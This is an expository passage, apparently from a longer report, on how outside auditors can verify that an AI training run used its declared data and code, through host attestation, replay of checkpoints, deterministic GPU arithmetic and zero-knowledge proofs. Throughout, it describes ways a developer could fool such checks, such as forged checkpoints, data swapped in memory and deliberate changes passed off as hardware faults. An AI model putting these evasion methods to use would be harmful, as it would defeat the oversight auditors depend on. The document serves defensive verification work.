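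Lockdown protects the kernel but not the programs that run on it. *TPM-Attest* states that lockdown's stricter mode stops root from attaching to running programs, but the manual lists no such restriction. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a separate setting, at its highest level, stops any program from attaching to another and cannot be lowered once set. An auditor should look for both protections in the measured image or kernel command line, because boot measurements do not show settings that an administrator applies later. The auditor should also ask who holds the signing key for kernel modules, because a developer who holds it can sign an altered NVIDIA driver.

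The IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory each device can access, guards against malicious cards. *TPM-Attest*'s software does not produce a report if the IOMMU is off. But the IOMMU has to let the GPU and its driver exchange data, and Lin and colleagues took over a host with the IOMMU on by corrupting data that the driver trusted. The IOMMU also does not stop the host from changing the GPU's own memory.

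Operators cannot remove all access to the machines, since someone has to repair them. Google Cloud requires more than one party to approve administrative actions, so that no single account can cause serious harm. This protects against a rogue employee, and against outsiders, who commonly start by taking over an employee's account. It offers little protection if the developer itself wants to deceive a regulator, because the approvers all work for the developer. To protect against that, one of the approvers would have to be from outside the company.

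Logs of administrators' actions have a similar weakness if the developer stores them. Servers should send each entry to an outside party immediately, before anyone can delete it. Even a complete log may show only that someone ran a maintenance program at 02:00, not what the program changed in memory.

Measuring more often is a poor substitute for removing operators' access. At an assumed 2 gigabytes per second, hashing the memory of an 80-gigabyte A100 takes 40 seconds, and the training program may change the weights many times during that time. Even with a faster hash, there would be no reference value to compare the result with, because nobody can predict the weights halfway through a run. The files that determine whether an image allows logins do not change, so an auditor can examine them once, and a quote after each startup can then show that the server started the same image.

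A developer's statement that nobody has access is not enough, because the people supposedly locked out may work for the developer. An outside auditor has to rebuild and search the image, as with AICert, and also check for access from outside the image. A BMC can usually restart the server and open a remote console whatever the operating system allows, so the auditor needs to know who can log in to it. Hypervisor access needs a similar check, and controlling physical access requires seals, cameras or site visits. A TPM quote covers none of these controls. If the auditor cannot verify them, they have to look for evidence in the computation itself.

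## Checking the computation itself by replay and proof

Host measurements do not reveal an administrator who swaps licensed books for pirated ones in memory, but a verifier can detect the swap by training on the licensed books again. Since a whole run costs too much to repeat, the verifier repeats a few randomly chosen parts of it:

1. The developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, including the optimizer's state, and records the data used between checkpoints.
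2. The verifier picks a pair of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
3. It loads the earlier one on hardware it trusts and runs the declared program on the declared data.
4. It compares the result with the later checkpoint.

In the toy example of the swap, the verifier retrains the segment and gets weights with the hash 52. The developer recorded 61, so the segment fails. Later segments still pass because they start from the altered weights and continue correctly, so the verifier can detect the swap only by checking the segment in which it happened.

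Replay tests the fifth claim, that the checkpoint results from the declared program and data. It works no matter who controlled the training servers, because the verifier reruns the computation itself.

### From Proof-of-Learning to Proof-of-Training-Data

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini et al., 2021) proposed replay mainly as a way to settle who owns a model. The owner keeps a log of weights, data and settings. For a thief who has only the final weights, faking such a log should take at least as much work as training the model.

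Jia and colleagues tested the idea on two image classifiers, each trained for 78,000 steps. Even with the same starting weights and data order, a replay differed slightly from the original run at each step, and the differences built up. On a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models, replaying one step of the smaller classifier gave an error of 0.001, and replaying the whole run gave 0.955. The verifier therefore has to replay short segments and accept any result within a tolerance. To save work, it checks only the largest changes in the weights, where Jia and colleagues expected forgeries to show.

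Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, fabricated intermediate checkpoints and adjusted the training data until each update fell within the tolerance. They reported that this took far fewer resources than honest training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, could not get one version of this attack to work and found that a verifier could block another by using shorter segments. But the group, which included several of Proof-of-Learning's designers, then built attacks that needed fewer resources and worked across different settings. The tolerance leaves room for false updates, and a forger who knows that the verifier checks the largest updates can control which ones it checks. They concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of how training behaves.

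A developer under audit is a more dangerous opponent than a thief, because it may be willing to spend more on deception than the training itself cost. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed Proof-of-Training-Data for this case. The developer gives the verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints. It must also derive the starting weights and the data order from a seed:

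*s* = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ *r*)

Each *d* is a training record, and *r* is a 32-bit number that the developer can vary to run several experiments. Changing one bit of any record changes the order completely. A forger cannot design a record that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, because the forger does not know what the weights will be when the program reaches that record.

Choi and colleagues also found a cheap test that covers every segment. A language model predicts text better if it has just trained on it, and the effect fades as training continues. The verifier calculates

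memorization = average loss on held-out text − loss on the record

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. The score should peak at the checkpoint just after the program used the record. Testing 1 percent of the data costs about 1.3 percent of the original training compute.

They simulated four kinds of cheating on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on 8.8 billion tokens:

| Cheating | What revealed it |
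|---|---|
| Joining two separate runs | A jump in the weights, and no memorization of the earlier data |
| Inventing checkpoints between two real ones | No memorization of the declared data |
| Leaving out declared data | Weak memorization in that segment |
| Adding undeclared data to a segment | An unusually large change in the weights, which replay confirmed |

The memorization test cannot detect added data, because the verifier does not have the added records. A developer who leaves out as much data as it adds can also hide the large change in the weights. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods miss small additions and so cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors. In the book swap, the test might reveal that the model never saw some of the licensed books, but only if the administrator replaced enough of them.

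### Why two GPUs produce different weights

The tolerance is Proof-of-Learning's main weakness, and a verifier could drop it if replay gave exactly the same weights. Rounding usually prevents this, because it makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. If a computer keeps three digits of every result, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because it rounds 100.4 to 100 each time. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different GPU models split it differently, so their results can differ.

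*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) has the trainer and auditor both compute in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each layer. This removes most differences between their results, but they can still round differently when a value falls almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers. If they were rounding to whole numbers, for example, one GPU might get 2.4999 and round down while the other gets 2.5001 and rounds up. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor copies those choices.

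With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights for an image classifier and a 117-million-parameter GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, but the trainer could not predict which ones, so it had to log far more. The GPT-2 log took 18 megabytes per 512-token step. At that rate, the GPT-2 run in Choi and colleagues' experiments would produce about 300 terabytes of logs. Srivastava and colleagues left training across many machines to future work.

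Later projects fix the order of the arithmetic instead of logging its effects. *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a software library that adds numbers in the same order on every device. Several parties train the same model and a referee settles any disagreement, which works as long as at least one party is honest. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) used RepOps to train a 1.61-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100s. Anyone can replay a training step on one ordinary GPU, a CPU or an Apple computer. That device does the work of each of the 48 GPUs in turn and produces exactly the same weights.

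At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues report, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to check a typical step and 2.4 years to check the whole run, so they invite many volunteers to check different steps. They write that the run's final hash "definitively proves" that the training happened as declared, but this will be true only once honest auditors have checked every step. The training was also about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software, a slowdown that few developers of large models would accept.

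Replay on the same type of GPU adds much less overhead. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) found that making every operation repeatable lengthened the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s by 1.6 percent with short texts and 8.2 percent with long ones. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 already has an end-to-end deterministic training system.

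Large runs often also split each layer among the GPUs in a server, which then have to exchange data. The settings that make this exchange repeatable cut its bandwidth by 64 or 89 percent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose custom software to avoid this loss but have not yet demonstrated it.

*Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces a GPU's rounding on a CPU without changing the GPU's software. Its results matched the GPU's for every matrix multiplication tested, on matrices of 4,096 by 4,096. A complete replay would need the same accuracy for the other operations and for the exchanges between GPUs.

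| Method | Where the verifier can replay | Largest test | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Other NVIDIA GPUs | 117 million parameters | 1.2 to 1.4 times the training time, plus large logs |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Other GPUs and CPUs | 1.61 billion parameters | About 5 times the training time |
| Repeatable settings tested by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | The same type of GPU | 7 billion parameters | 1.6 to 8.2 percent more time |
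| *Hawkeye* | CPUs | One matrix multiplication | None |

For most audits, the best choice is probably to rent the same GPUs the developer used.

### How many segments to check

If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

With 1 percent of segments false and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Large deceptions are easy to catch. If a developer secretly trained on twice the declared data, half the segments might be false, and seven checks would find one with 99 percent probability. Small deceptions are much harder to catch, as these figures for a run with 10,000 segments show:

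| False segments | Chance of detection with 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

Checking 300 segments takes about 3 percent of the original compute, but reliably finding a single false segment requires repeating almost the whole run. A saboteur may need only one false segment, since Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor hardly grows with the dataset. The verifier can also check segments with unusual weight changes or weak memorization, but these checks should not replace the random ones, because a forger can prepare for a predictable rule.

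An exact comparison will also fail some honest segments. GPUs occasionally produce a wrong number without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one such error in every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 100 to 1,000 errors in a run the size of Llama 3's largest. If each error fell in a different one of 10,000 segments, 300 checks would fail between 3 and 30 honest segments.

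The verifier can trace a failure to the first step that differs by comparing hashes within the segment. Swapped data would change the results of a whole batch, whereas a hardware fault may start with one number on one GPU. But a careful developer could disguise a deliberate change as a fault, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list telling the two apart as an open problem.

### What TPM records add

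Random checks work only if the developer commits to its account of the training run before learning which segments the verifier will choose. Otherwise, the developer could prepare honest checkpoints for those segments alone, or adjust the data to fit false checkpoints, as Zhang and colleagues did. Fang and colleagues consider such commitments a promising way to repair Proof-of-Learning.

The chain of checkpoint hashes in the TPM can provide the commitments needed for replay, as long as its entries also fix the data order and the random seeds. After storing each quote, the verifier chooses which training segments to replay, using randomness that the developer cannot predict.

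Sending ordinary hashes to an outside party would commit the developer to its account of the training run just as firmly as using a TPM. The TPM also links the hashes to a server and its startup software, which gives some evidence of where the training ran. Replay cannot give that evidence, because any cluster with the same hardware could have produced the same weights.

The verifier should choose segments to replay as the run proceeds. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the weights and optimizer state take up 5.67 terabytes, so keeping 10,000 checkpoints would require 57 petabytes. If the verifier chooses soon after each entry arrives, the developer can delete most of the other checkpoints.

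### What replay cannot show

The verifier can replay only the runs that the developer discloses, so it cannot check runs on unlisted machines. The record also has to start from random weights that match the declared seed, or any earlier training remains unchecked.

A successful replay shows which bytes the program used, but not whether the developer had a licence for them. It also does not show whether anyone copied the weights, since copying does not change them.

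Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, is harder to check because the training data do not exist when the run begins. Choi and colleagues exclude it because their method requires the developer to derive the seed from those data. The verifier would also have to regenerate the model's attempts as well as repeat the updates.

Replay also requires the developer to hand over its data, code and weights, which are its most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. The cluster would have to be large, since storing the 405-billion-parameter model's weights and optimizer state in GPU memory takes at least 71 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each.

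### Proving training without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to hand over those secrets, because it lets a verifier confirm the result of a computation without seeing the private inputs. Checking the proof is quick, but producing it usually takes far more work than the computation itself.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training is much harder to prove than a model's answer to one question, because training is long, often involves randomness, and has steps that each build on the last. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a model with 10 million parameters.

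Some newer methods reduce the work by proving less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only fine-tuning that changes a small set of added weights and leaves the base model fixed. Its proof fails if someone swaps a record or skips an update. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a committed model reaches a stated loss on given text. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the work needed for this kind of proof does not depend on the number of training steps. But the proof does not show how the weights were produced, since a model trained on pirated books could reach the same loss.

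Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to prove individual steps of a frontier run:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate results in each layer at every step, while a device under the auditor's control hashes the traffic between servers.
3. The auditor picks a step and some of its results at random.
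4. The developer repeats the step and produces a proof that the chosen results are correct and match the earlier hashes.

Earlier systems convert a model's arithmetic into a simpler form before proving it, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed. This design checks the GPU's actual rounding. It saves work by sampling within each step, using the same formula as for segments. If an error affects 1 percent of the results, the chance that 4,605 samples all miss it is about 10⁻²⁰. Detecting an error that affects fewer results with the same reliability takes proportionally more samples.

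Most of the cost figures are projections:

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time for repeatable training, 7 billion parameters on 8 GPUs | 1.6 to 8.2% | Measured |
| Total extra training cost, 405 billion parameters | About 2 to 10% | Projected |
| Proof of one full step on 1,024 GPUs | About 7 hours and $14,000 | Projected |
| Suggested set of checks for a $100 million run | About $326,000 | Projected |
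| Time until a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Projected |

The suggested set includes 10 proofs of full steps and thousands of narrower checks. If 1 percent of steps were false, 10 full proofs would have about a 10 percent chance of covering a false step. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take 300 full proofs and cost about $4.3 million.

The largest uncertainty is whether the central proof will work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues state that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof, in the GPU's own arithmetic, of backpropagation for a full language model. Backpropagation is the calculation that determines how to change each weight. They call this the riskiest of 13 open problems and say that failing to solve it would force a redesign. Their plan also does not yet cover reinforcement learning, runs across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which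 use only some of their parameters for each token.

They nevertheless argue against waiting for new verification chips, which they estimate would take six to ten years to design, manufacture and deploy. A few companies would also control the designs, so rival governments might not accept the chips as a basis for an international agreement. The argument is strongest for existing clusters, since new chips would not help verify training on hardware such as the A100.

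But the proposal needs new hardware too. Building an open, verified device that can hash network traffic at 400 gigabits per second or more is another of the 13 problems. Until one exists, early users would rely on attested network cards such as NVIDIA's BlueField, which means trusting a chip company.
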